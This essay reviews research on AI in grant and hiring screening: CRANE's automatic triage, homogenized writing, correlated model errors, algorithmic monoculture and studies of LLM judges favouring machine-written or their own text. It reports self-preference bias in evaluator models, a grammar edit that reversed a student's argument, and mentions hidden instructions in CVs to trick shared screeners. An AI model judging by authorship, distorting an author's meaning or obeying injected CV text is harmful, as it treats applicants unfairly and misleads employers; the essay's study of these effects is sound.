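One of the networks it supports, a group of cyber security researchers called CRANE, had already gone further. CRANE had about £580,000 to distribute in grants of up to £50,000, according to its *Securing Trust, Autonomy, and Resilience in Future Cyber Ecosystems*. The call closed on 31 July 2026. In September, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that AI had rejected half of the proposals before anyone read them. After academics protested, CRANE promised to redo the review, according to the magazine's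 *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (2026).

The automatic screening, which CRANE called "triage", was the funding decision for the rejected half of the proposals. Some of the proposals were probably AI-assisted too, which would make this a rare documented case of AI use on both sides of grant funding. Automatic screening may have appealed partly because the grants were small, since several hours of expert reading are hard to justify for an award of £10,000.

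A screen like this could throw away good proposals. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Yusuf, 2026) compared six open-weight models' scores for 2,267 recent British proposals with those of the original reviewers. The best model, Gemma 3 27B, scored each proposal ten times with varied prompts. Its average scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' averages, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.

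If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a funder that used a model this accurate to reject half its proposals would lose 41% of those that reviewers would put in the top half and about 31% of those they would put in the top tenth. Rejecting at random would lose 50% of each group. CRANE used its own tool, which may have been better or worse, and models newer than Gemma 3 may well do better.

Reviewers aren't a reliable standard either. The average correlation between two of them was only 0.24, compared with 0.19 between the model and a single reviewer. Yusuf therefore suggests that a model could replace one reviewer, or help pick out the weakest proposals for quick rejection. The first use seems safer, because other reviewers can outvote the model. The model did much worse at the final panel stage, where its correlation with individual panel members was 0.14, compared with 0.38 between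 the members themselves.

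## Homogenization: similar texts and similar decisions

Other reviewers can outvote a model that misjudges a proposal, but not if they consult the same model and get the same wrong answer. This is one kind of homogenization, in which texts or decisions from different people become more alike. The term covers three things that need separate measures:

| What becomes alike | Example | Measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
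| Style | Every letter has the same polished tone | Share of four-word phrases that also appear in other texts |
| Content | Every letter makes the same points | Average pairwise similarity, or the share of texts with the most common idea |
| Outcomes | Every employer rejects the same applicant | Share of applicants whom all employers reject, compared with the share expected if they decided independently |

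Similar style, similar content and similar decisions can each occur without the others. For example, ten applicants can describe ten different careers in the same style, and five employers who share a scoring model can all reject the same person even if no two application letters are alike.

Average pairwise similarity uses embeddings, the lists of numbers with which Qian and colleagues compared grant proposals. Software gives each pair of texts a score, close to 1 if they are nearly identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated, and averages the scores:

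average similarity = sum of the scores for all pairs ÷ number of pairs

If three letters have pairwise scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the average is 0.8. Embeddings mainly reflect a text's subject, but wording affects them too, so a high average can come from shared style as well as shared ideas.

### Has writing become more uniform?

Early experiments mostly followed people through a single writing session. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) summarises several of them. Arnold and colleagues (2020) found that predictive text made people's image captions shorter and more predictable. Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that ideas from a model made individual stories more creative but more similar to one another.

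It is harder to tell whether writing in general has become more uniform. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) say that it has in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, citing a study that Sourati led. The study found that LLM-written texts vary less in style than human ones, and that variation is falling on Reddit, in scientific writing and in peer-reviewed journals. As a result, it is harder to infer an author's personality or background from their writing. According to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026), the study covered 880,000 texts and found that their core content stayed the same.

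Kosch and colleagues' own results point away from homogenization. They analysed all 14,262 papers from 44 years of CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. Words became longer and the papers harder to read, but this change began before ChatGPT was released. The vocabulary within each paper also became more varied.

A varied vocabulary doesn't rule out homogenization, because authors could all have adopted the same extra words. A better test is how many four-word phrases different papers share. Kosch and colleagues measured this in random samples of 25 papers from each year. Sharing began to rise in 2021, again too early for ChatGPT to be the cause, and by 2026 it was back at its historical level. Papers at this conference therefore show no sign of a lasting convergence in phrasing. This may not hold for Reddit posts or cover letters, which get much less attention than a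 conference paper that authors revise for months.

When styles do converge, they may converge on the style of one group. Liapis and Panagopoulos report that Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles. Sourati and colleagues cite similar evidence that LLM-written college application essays disproportionately resembled those of affluent applicants. A less affluent applicant who uses an LLM may benefit if the reader expects that style, but her essay then contains less of what made her different.

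### When editing changes the argument

Models can also change what people argue. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), 100 Americans wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. A random 55 could use GPT-4o-mini however they liked, and the other 45 had no model. Among those with access, 28 wrote most of the text themselves and 27 relied heavily on the model. Another model then classified each essay as for, against or neutral.

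The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the control group, who wrote without a model. This is a relative increase, such as a rise from 30% to 51%. Heavy users found their essays less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as the control group was with theirs. Lighter users' essays resembled those written without a model.

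Access to the model was assigned at random, but participants chose how heavily to rely on it. People without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let the model write, and they might have written neutral essays even without it. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem, but it would dilute any effect of heavy use.

A second experiment doesn't depend on who chose to use a model. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, each of which the student had revised after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the original drafts and the comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions ranging from general revision to grammar correction only.

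They compared word frequencies on a scale where 0 means no change and higher values mean more of the vocabulary changed. The students' own revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. General revisions by Claude Haiku, which distorted the essays least, averaged 0.48, and many by GPT-5-mini scored above 0.7. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models used 31–56% fewer pronouns and 40–87% more adjectives, so the essays became less personal.

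The models' edits also moved the essays' embeddings further than the students' revisions did, and all in roughly the same direction. That alone doesn't make the essays more alike, because they could all have moved while staying as far apart as before. Abdulhai and colleagues report that the essays also became less diverse, but the embedding evidence is mainly plots that reduce hundreds of dimensions to two, which can make a group look tighter than it is.

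The evidence that the models' small edits changed anyone's conclusion consists of examples. One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons", so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Asked only to fix the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that the *drawbacks* did not outweigh the *benefits*, and that America was not ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. The edit reversed the student's reason and removed "perhaps". Nobody has counted how often this happens, so the study's figure for neutral essays shouldn't be applied to people who only want their grammar checked.

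### Do different models have the same ideas?

Applicants may submit similar texts even when they use different chatbots. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a product description, and collected 50 responses to each request from each model. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" in an advertisement for phone cases.

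Any two people who describe the same phone case in English will write fairly similar texts, so comparing 0.8 with the 0.1 to 0.2 for responses to unrelated requests makes it look more extraordinary than it is. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a fairer comparison in the original data. They took pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as one that compared time to a river and one that compared it to a thief. These pairs already had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72.

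Between 20% and 32% of the different-idea pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-request pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. So models repeat themselves more than the request alone would explain, but only by a factor of two or three. Jiang and colleagues now describe the unrelated responses as only a reference for the scale.

Counting ideas directly avoids the problem with embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the responses compared time to a river, down from 90% for the older models. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. The river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so you would have to ask people to know whether 80% is unusual. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this on a small scale with paid online participants, but didn't use the answers because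 they suspected that most came from LLMs.

Wenger and Kenett (2025) did compare LLMs with people. On creative tasks, the LLMs' responses were much more similar to one another than people's were, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). This result and the count of rivers make it likely that people who ask different models for ideas end up with fewer distinct ideas between them than they would have had without the models.

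Better prompts reduce the similarity somewhat. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write like a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose, the share of classifiable responses that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. However, the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly. Cover letters will probably vary more than metaphors about time, because applicants supply different CVs. They are most likely to converge in the parts that the applicant gives the model no information about, such as her reasons for wanting the job.

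### Five employers and one mistake

Suppose five employers each wrongly reject a good applicant with probability 0.2. If their errors are independent, all five reject her with probability 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about 1 in 3,000. If they share one model that gives them all the same answer, the probability is 0.2, which is 625 times as high.

A good applicant gets one wrong rejection on average, whether the evaluators are separate or shared. With separate evaluators, 67% of good applicants get at least one, but hardly anyone gets five. With a shared evaluator, 80% get none and 20% get five.

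This can happen even when employers' evaluators overlap only in part. Suppose half of each employer's wrong rejections come from a flaw all five share, such as a bias against career breaks, and the other half are independent. Each employer still wrongly rejects 20% of good applicants, but now 10% of good applicants are rejected by all five.

Different models share some flaws. Kim and colleagues compared how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a separate set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated test-takers would agree more often than chance, and these gaps overstate how similar the models' errors are.

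Models from the same company agreed on their errors more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. The models in this study are now at least about two years old. If the pattern has continued, today's best models make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and simulated employers who interview the top quarter of applicants. They measured the systemic exclusion rate:

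exclusion rate = applicants whom no employer interviews ÷ all applicants

If 20 employers each picked a quarter of applicants at random to interview, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interviews. When the simulated employers used 20 different models, the rate was around 20%. With one shared model it has to be 75%, because every employer interviews the same quarter. Part of the 20% is legitimate, since all the employers were filling the same kind of job and some of the résumés were probably a poor fit for it.

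### How a more accurate evaluator can make everyone worse off

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The usual worry is that they will all fail together when something unexpected happens. Kleinberg and Raghavan argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that monoculture can do harm even when nothing unexpected happens and the algorithm is better than the people it replaces.

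In their model, two employers each hire one person. Each ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm that would give both employers the same ranking. They hire in random order, and each takes the candidate it ranked highest among those still available.

In an invented example, three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either of two employers. A human evaluator ranks them correctly 60% of the time and otherwise puts them in random order. The algorithm ranks them correctly 63% of the time. The table gives the average value of the person an employer hires.

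| | The other employer uses its own evaluator | The other employer uses the algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **This employer uses its own evaluator** | 6.60 | 6.56 |
| **This employer uses the algorithm** | 6.72 | 6.58 |

Each employer does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does. So both adopt it and get 6.58, though they could have had 6.60 by keeping their own evaluators.

The loss comes from the employer who hires second. If the first employer's ranking is wrong, that employer may pass over the best candidate. A second employer with its own evaluator then has a good chance of finding her, but one that uses the same ranking takes the next person on it.

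Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that for any level of human accuracy, a slightly more accurate algorithm exists that leads to this result, provided that the rankings meet two conditions:

- When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is better, on average, than the second candidate on the same list.
- The employer who hires second does better if the first employer used a less accurate ranking.

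Only some common ways of modelling rankings meet both conditions. Sharing has no effect in one standard model, and it helps in a case with 15 candidates.

The size of the loss varies widely. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, with three employers, each gets 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. In another, the loss is about 4%. It can be far larger if some candidates would cost an employer more than their work is worth. In some such cases, employers would gain overall under the best possible choice of evaluators but lose overall when they share the algorithm. But if the algorithm is much better than the human evaluators, everyone gains from it. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when employers choose their own sources of advice, even in the worst case the people hired are worth at least half as much as under the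 best possible choice of sources. This holds as long as no candidate would cost more than their work is worth and each source is more likely than not to rank any two candidates correctly.

Kim and colleagues' simulations with real résumés suggest that accuracy matters more than variety. The applicants whom people had rated highest had the lowest chance of being hired when all employers used the same randomly chosen model, and the highest chance when each employer used a recent model from a different company. This was true even though the recent models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models.

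### Similar letters, shared evaluator

Homogenized letters make a shared evaluator's mistakes more likely. Suppose that an applicant's letter deserves 2 points more than average, that an evaluator's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, and that five employers each shortlist everyone who scores above average. If a model rewrites all the letters, and hers is now only half a point better than average, the same errors matter much more. These are the chances that all five employers leave her out:

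| | Five separate evaluators | One shared evaluator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Letters differ as before** | Almost 0% | 2% |
| **Letters have become similar** | 0.3% | 31% |

Similar letters add 0.3 percentage points to her risk of exclusion with separate evaluators, but about 29 points with a shared one. Most of the harm therefore comes from the interaction between similar letters and a shared evaluator. It would be greater if the evaluator's scores were closer together.

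The example is a worst case because it assumes the shared evaluator makes exactly the same error every time it scores her letter. In practice, a model can give the same letter slightly different scores on different runs, and employers who use the same model may give it different criteria. Both would make the five decisions less alike.

There is evidence for each half of the argument. On Freelancer.com and in the Dutch experiment with students, weaker writers gained most from AI help, which narrows the differences between letters. Kim and colleagues showed that models share errors when they rate résumés, but they did not study résumés that LLMs had helped to write. We can therefore only infer that the two effects multiply in real hiring. Whether they do also depends on how many employers rely on the same few models, which nobody outside the companies seems to know.

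A shared evaluator also gives all applicants the same target, so a trick that works on one employer's model, such as hidden instructions in a CV, will work on the others. If employers use different evaluators, a trick may work on only one of them, so applicants have more reason to improve their real qualifications, which raises their score with all of them. Hedden and Raghavan note in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) that an applicant could still choose one employer and game its algorithm, so variety reduces the incentive to do this but doesn't remove it.

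### The case for shared standards

Raghavan, who helped start the debate about monoculture, now argues together with Hedden that it is less harmful than critics suppose. Their main reply to the fear of exclusion is that employers have jobs to fill. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without a job whether the employers use one algorithm or 90. An employer that loses its first choice moves down the list, so being rejected by one employer doesn't mean being rejected by the next.

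This is a good answer to anyone who reads Kim and colleagues' exclusion rate as a forecast of unemployment, since the rate is based on interviews, not jobs. It is less satisfactory for the good applicant in the example. If the algorithm misjudged her, the job she would have had goes to a worse candidate, and she has no other evaluator to appeal to.

Hedden and Raghavan also point out that people's errors are correlated. Hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a foreign accent, so 0.00032 is not a realistic figure for human employers. But people don't all make the same errors. In Yusuf's grant data, two expert reviewers agreed only weakly, so a second reviewer could well support a proposal that the first disliked. I know of no direct comparison between recruiters' errors and those of the models that would replace them.

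Shared standards can also help outsiders. When every employer judges differently, each application is another chance at a job, so people with the time and money to send many have an advantage. In Kim and colleagues' simulated market, applying to 30 employers instead of one made applicants about seven times as likely to find a job if employers chose at random, but only about twice as likely if all employers used the same model. Sharing a model would therefore weaken one of the incentives to send so many applications. Applicants who got a job also got one they liked better, because the people at the top of a shared ranking can choose among several offers. And a regulator checking for discrimination has one algorithm to examine instead of dozens.

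Employers could keep some of the benefits of variety by sharing an average of several evaluators' scores. Hedden and Raghavan simulated this with 1,000 candidates. The shared average chose the best people, separate evaluators did almost as well, and a single shared evaluator did worse than both. But the simulated evaluators made independent errors, and averaging can't remove an error that all of them make. Averaging would help less with today's language models, and employers would have to pay for every evaluator they included.

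The objection that Hedden and Raghavan find most persuasive concerns learning. If the first few recruiters on a hiring platform scroll past a candidate, the platform may rate her as weak and stop showing her. To study this, they simulated 1,000 people choosing one after another between two options of unknown quality, each picking the one with the better record so far. When everyone saw the same record, the group failed more often to identify the better option than when separate groups kept their own records. An unlucky start could make everyone sharing a record stop trying a good option, while a group with its own record might still be trying it. A newcomer ranked low on a shared platform has the same problem, because she needs work to build the record that would correct her rank.

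## Do models prefer text written by models?

Many evaluators could share the mistake of preferring machine-written text. If employers' models scored machine-written application letters above equally good human ones, an applicant who wrote her own would lose points with every employer. This preference could take two forms. AI–AI preference means that a model favours text by any model over equally good human text. Self-preference means that a model favours its own output over equally good text from any other source, including another model.

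Both definitions contain the words "equally good", and most of the disagreement in this research is about how to establish that.

### Four explanations for one choice

Suppose a model compares two cover letters for the same applicant, one that she wrote herself and one that the same model drafted for her, and picks the draft. At least four things could explain this, and they can occur together:

- **Quality:** the draft is the better letter.
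- **Style:** the evaluator gives higher scores to a certain way of writing, whoever uses it.
- **Own output:** the evaluator scores its own text above equally good text by another model.
- **Label:** the prompt says who wrote each letter, and the score depends on that.

One experiment could separate the possible reasons for such a preference. For each applicant, researchers would collect the applicant's own letter and drafts by models A and B. Experienced recruiters and both models would judge all three without labels. For a second round of judging, a third model would rewrite the letters in the same style. A third round would add labels saying who wrote each letter, half of them false.

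| Explanation | Result that would support it |
| --- | --- |
| Quality | Recruiters prefer the drafts as strongly as the models do |
| Style | Both models favour both drafts more than recruiters do, and less so after the rewriting |
| Own output | Model A rates A's draft higher than model B rates that same draft |
| Label | Scores follow the label even when it is false |

Nobody seems to have run the whole experiment, but several studies have run parts of it.

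### People and models choose between the same texts

In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues compared people's choices with models' choices. They took human-written descriptions of 109 products from an online shop, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films, and had models write a second version of each. Models then saw each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and chose which product to recommend, which paper to include in a literature review or which film to buy. People chose between the same kinds of pairs without knowing who had written what. The table shows how often people and models chose the model-written version.

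| | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

Only the type of reader changes in this comparison, so the difference between people's and models' preferences is an interaction effect. For GPT-4's product descriptions, the difference is 53 percentage points. Quality, at least by human standards, doesn't explain this well, because people preferred the human-written descriptions. For papers and films, people also leaned towards GPT-4's text, so the models' preference there may partly reflect quality. Self-preference doesn't fully explain the results either, because models also favoured other models' descriptions.

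Laurito and colleagues used only 13 research assistants for the human comparison, six for each kind of text, and call it preliminary. If all six judged the same number of pairs, one person with unusual taste could move the human figure by up to 17 points, which is the whole gap for papers. The film summaries are also a weaker test than the other texts because the models wrote them from just the title and year, so the two versions could differ in content as well as style.

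Some models also tend to pick whichever text comes first, which probably makes their preference for machine-written text look smaller than it is. GPT-4 picked the first text for 73% of film pairs. Suppose a model picks the first text regardless of content in 80% of cases and, in the other 20%, picks the machine-written one nine times out of ten. If the order is reversed half the time, the measured preference is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%.

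### Résumés with a new opening

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested models on 2,245 résumés that people had written on a résumé-building site before LLMs were in wide use. They removed the opening summary from each résumé and had a model write a new one from the rest. The same model then saw only the two summaries and picked the stronger one.

After statistical controls for quality, the five larger models, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, favoured their own summaries by 67% to 82%. These percentages are gaps between two probabilities:

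gap = P(picks its own summary) − P(picks the human one)

A gap of 82% means the model picked its own summary about 91 times in 100 and the human one 9 times. Xu and colleagues also had the models polish the human summary instead of writing a new one, which is closer to what many applicants do. The gap was generally smaller in that case but still large.

One of the study's two controls for quality was a regression that adjusted for measurable features of the text, such as length, tone, grammar and similarity to the rest of the résumé. These features don't measure whether a summary picks out the applicant's most relevant achievement. Some of them also describe style, so adjusting for them may remove part of a style preference while leaving part of the difference in quality.

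Length is another difficulty. The human summaries ran from 3 to 1,216 words, while the models had to write between 32 and 84, the range that covers the middle half of the human summaries. Adjusting for word count in a regression may not fully account for the shortest and longest summaries.

The second control is more convincing. Eighteen people, recruited online, each compared 30 pairs of summaries without knowing who had written them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B consistently picked their own summaries even when people had judged the human one better. Quality alone doesn't easily explain this, although only three people judged each pair and they weren't professional recruiters.

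Even so, the experiment can't show that these models favoured text because it was their own. To show that, Xu and colleagues would also have needed to test whether GPT-4o prefers DeepSeek-V3's summaries to human ones. If it does so just as strongly, the 82% reflects a general preference for AI-written text.

Comparisons between models by Xu and colleagues suggest that apparent self-preference may reflect differences in quality. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over GPT-4o's by 28 points, and GPT-4o also favoured DeepSeek-V3's summaries, by 39 points. The two models agreed about which summaries were better, and GPT-4o's preference was stronger. Other pairings fit self-preference better. GPT-4o favoured its own summaries over Llama's by 45 points, while Llama was almost indifferent between the two. When Xu and colleagues used human judgements to control for quality, none of the comparisons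 between models showed a statistically significant self-preference.

### From a preference to a shortlist

Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. In each run, a model chose four of ten résumés, which included two versions for each of five candidates, one written by a human and one rewritten by a model. Applicants who had used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest advantages in fields such as sales and accounting. If these are relative increases, rewritten résumés took about 2.5 of the four places at the top of that range. But the researchers also use "more likely" for gaps in percentage points, and a 60-point gap would mean 3.5 places.

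The simulation has no human recruiter for comparison, so it can't separate a biased choice from a reasonable one. Its result also depends on half the résumés being human-written, because if all ten applicants had used the employer's model, none would have gained an advantage.

Simple measures reduced the gap. Telling the evaluator to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text lowered the gap from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o, from 79% to 30% for Llama and from 72% to 60% for DeepSeek-V3. A majority vote with two very small models lowered it to between 23% and 30%. Xu and colleagues report relative reductions of 17% to 63%, but their table includes one of 71%.

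Voting may have reduced self-preference largely by adding random votes. The two small models showed little or no self-preference, which could mean that they chose almost at random. If the main model picks its own text with probability p and the other two votes are coin tosses, the panel picks that model's text with probability 0.25 + 0.5p, which halves the gap exactly. GPT-4o's gap would fall from 82% to 41% without any model judging more fairly, and the panel would also be worse at recognising good résumés. The actual gap fell somewhat further, so the small models may have contributed more than random votes. The instruction seems the better remedy because it doesn't add random votes, but its effect varied a lot.

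The models used in this experiment and by Laurito and colleagues all date from 2024 or earlier. Employers now have far stronger ones, so neither the 82% nor the 89% is a good estimate for screening in late 2026.

### Can a model recognise its own text?

Both of these remedies build on an earlier finding in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then asked each model which of two summaries was its own and, separately, which was better. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. "Recognise" here means only that a model's answers are right more often than chance, and the researchers don't claim that a model has any notion of itself.

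They also trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. The more accurate a model became, the more strongly it favoured them. This fits the idea that recognition causes self-preference but doesn't prove it. Models they trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the lengths of texts, showed the same relationship between recognition and self-preference.

One result from Panickssery and colleagues accounts for differences in quality, which a simple count of votes does not. If two models compare pairs of summaries, one written by each model, and agree on which is better, the rates at which they choose their own should add up to 100%. For example, if GPT-4 picks its own summary 70% of the time, GPT-3.5 should pick its own 30% of the time. The totals were above 100%, so at least one model in each pair was rating its own work too highly.

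Swapping the labels showing who had written each summary reversed the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in one of two collections of articles, but made no clear difference in the other.

### Replacing the judge's answer with another wrong answer

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) is the most serious challenge to the research on self-preference. Earlier studies tried to control for quality by counting only the cases in which a model chose its own answer over a better one. But these cases involve questions that the model finds hard, so it may also fail to recognise the right answer and will sometimes pick a wrong one, whoever wrote it.

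To measure this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model and had the judge vote again. The opponent, a better answer from a third model, stayed the same:

excess = P(votes for its own wrong answer) − P(votes for another model's wrong answer)

When Qwen2.5-7B judged pairs of answers to MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, it voted for its own wrong answer over an opponent's right one with an average probability of 52.8%. Earlier methods would count all of that as self-preference. But when another model's wrong answer replaced its own, Qwen still voted for the wrong answer with an average probability of 42.5%, so only the remaining 10.3 points depend on whose answer it was. For Llama-3.1-8B, the two figures were 35.5% and 35.2%, a difference of 0.3 points.

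Roytburg and colleagues applied this test to 37,448 comparisons, using the set-ups of four earlier papers. On average, it accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. In the news summaries from Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-4 voted for its own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less often than for inferior summaries by other models.

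The remaining 10.4% is an average over very different cases. Llama-3.3-70B kept an excess of 23 points on MMLU but none on a set of mathematics problems. The average reduction was also smaller for open-ended requests (79%) and questions about truthfulness (68%) than for the mathematics problems (99%). The open-ended requests are more like cover letters, but the test is weakest for them because a panel of other models decided which answers were worse, and two answers that both lose to a third may still differ in quality.

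Roytburg and colleagues attribute the 89.6% to uncertainty. They found that judges were about as undecided about another model's wrong answers as about their own. But the test shows only that the votes didn't depend on which model wrote the wrong answer. Some votes could reflect a mistake that several models share, and Kim and colleagues found that such mistakes are common.

The substitution replaces one model's text with another model's, so any general preference for machine-written text appears in both terms of the formula and cancels. The 89.6% is therefore a correction to claims about self-preference. It doesn't measure how a model would treat a letter that the applicant wrote herself, which matters even more for hiring.

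### The same text before different judges

Self-preference is easier to see when researchers compare different judges' scores for the same text, rather than one judge's scores for different texts. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how much difference this makes. In the study, four families of open-weight models, each from a single developer and generation, judged pairs of answers from all four families. When judging answers from its own family, a model saw only those of a smaller or larger model, never its own.

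| | Qwen | Yi |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Support from its own family's judge | 62.0% | 49.7% |
| Support from the other three families' judges | 54.4% | 42.1% |
| Average support the family's judge gave the *other* families | 46.0% | 50.1% |

Comparing the first row with the second holds the answers fixed, and shows the same 7.6-point advantage for a model's own family in both Qwen and Yi. The average advantage across all four families was 6.7 points, and it persisted when Awuni and colleagues controlled for the judgements of two human annotators. Comparing the first row with the third makes Qwen seem to favour its own family by 16 points and Yi not at all, because that comparison also reflects the quality of the answers, and Qwen wrote better ones while Yi wrote worse ones.

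They also found that text from a judge's own family is more predictable to that judge, which is a likely reason for the preference. On average, the tokens in an answer were about twice as probable to a judge from the same family as to one from another family. Accounting for this reduced the family effect by 61%. This is a correlation, but it would explain how a model can favour familiar text without identifying its author. Unlike collusion, this kind of favouritism requires no agreement between the two models.

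Changing the style of the answers also seems to reduce a judge's preference for its own. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much more often a judge picked its own answers than a panel of two other models picked them. For Llama-3.1-8B, the difference fell from 18.7 points to 7.2 after another model rewrote all the answers in one lively style.

### Two tests on models from 2026

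Two studies of models from 2026 seem to contradict each other. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style as a factor. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 story elements, such as events or settings, from a fixed list of 200, and repeated this 30 times. The models then rated the selections. All the models used the same pre-written sentences, so a selection reflected a model's taste but not its wording.

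Seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher average scores. Chae and colleagues controlled for the quality of each selection and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. The average self-preference was then 0.003 points on a seven-point scale. With all ten judges included, it was 0.18 points, but the average was not significant when the calculation let the effect differ between judges. The effect varied considerably between judges, so some models may still prefer their own selections.

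The researchers then attached labels to selections that each judge had rated about equally. Labelling a selection "your own selection" rather than attributing it to "another language model" raised its score by 0.43 points, whether or not the label was true. In a smaller test with research proposals, the label raised the overall score by 0.2 on a ten-point scale but slightly lowered the score for feasibility.

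The medical study *The Judge Is Not Impartial* found a bias in every judge. In it, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions that doctors had asked in their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing who had written them. The main measure holds the answer fixed:

answer rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from its own model

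On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models did. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, 2.94 places. The other judges gave its answers an average rank of about 4.7, while Sol gave them 1.7. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers first almost every time, but the other judges already ranked them about second, so its bias was only one place. The bias persisted when the judges had no scoring criteria, and telling the judges who wrote each answer reduced it by about 8%.

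The studies can both be right. Chae and colleagues kept the wording constant, while the medical answers differed in wording, length and layout. If style causes most self-preference, self-preference should disappear in the first study and appear in the second. The labels also differed. "Your own selection" identifies the text as the model's own, but "GPT-5.6 Sol" may not, because a model may have no information that this is its name.

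The medical result has another possible explanation. A model that wrongly considers a drug the best choice will recommend it and also give high marks to answers that recommend it. The formula adjusts for the other judges' ratings of an answer's quality, but not for differences of medical opinion. Ansari and colleagues didn't try replacing a model's answer with one that gave the same advice in other words. Their review by doctors is also incomplete, so nobody knows whether the other judges were closer to the truth.

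### Cover letters from eleven models

*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test of current models in hiring. It used ten job advertisements and 50 real CVs for each, half from strong candidates and half from moderately suitable ones. Eleven models wrote a letter for every candidate, and nine of them then scored the applications from 1 to 10.

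When the evaluators saw only the letters, they largely agreed about which models wrote the best ones. Letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above average, and letters by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that an applicant can run on a laptop, scored 0.53 below. When the evaluators also saw the CV, the largest advantage fell to 0.12 points. By comparison, strong candidates' CVs scored 2.25 points higher than moderate candidates' CVs.

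Self-preference was small too. With letter and CV together, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored its own letters 0.22 points above its average for all writers, GPT-5-mini 0.19 and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.14. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed none. These figures still mix self-preference with quality, because the other evaluators also rated these three models' letters highly. Subtracting the other evaluators' average scores for the same letters leaves about 0.14 for DeepSeek, 0.08 for GPT-5-mini and 0.02 for Gemini.

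Small differences can still decide who gets an interview. In the worst combination, where moderate candidates used a favoured model and strong candidates a disfavoured one, about 1.8 of 25 strong candidates lost their places to weaker ones. Pagan and colleagues traced the differences mainly to readability and to how closely a letter matched the advertisement, and found little sign of a separate "fingerprint" that evaluators responded to. This suggests that the evaluators preferred a certain style rather than their own output. The differences could also reflect quality, since a small model may write worse letters and no recruiter read them.

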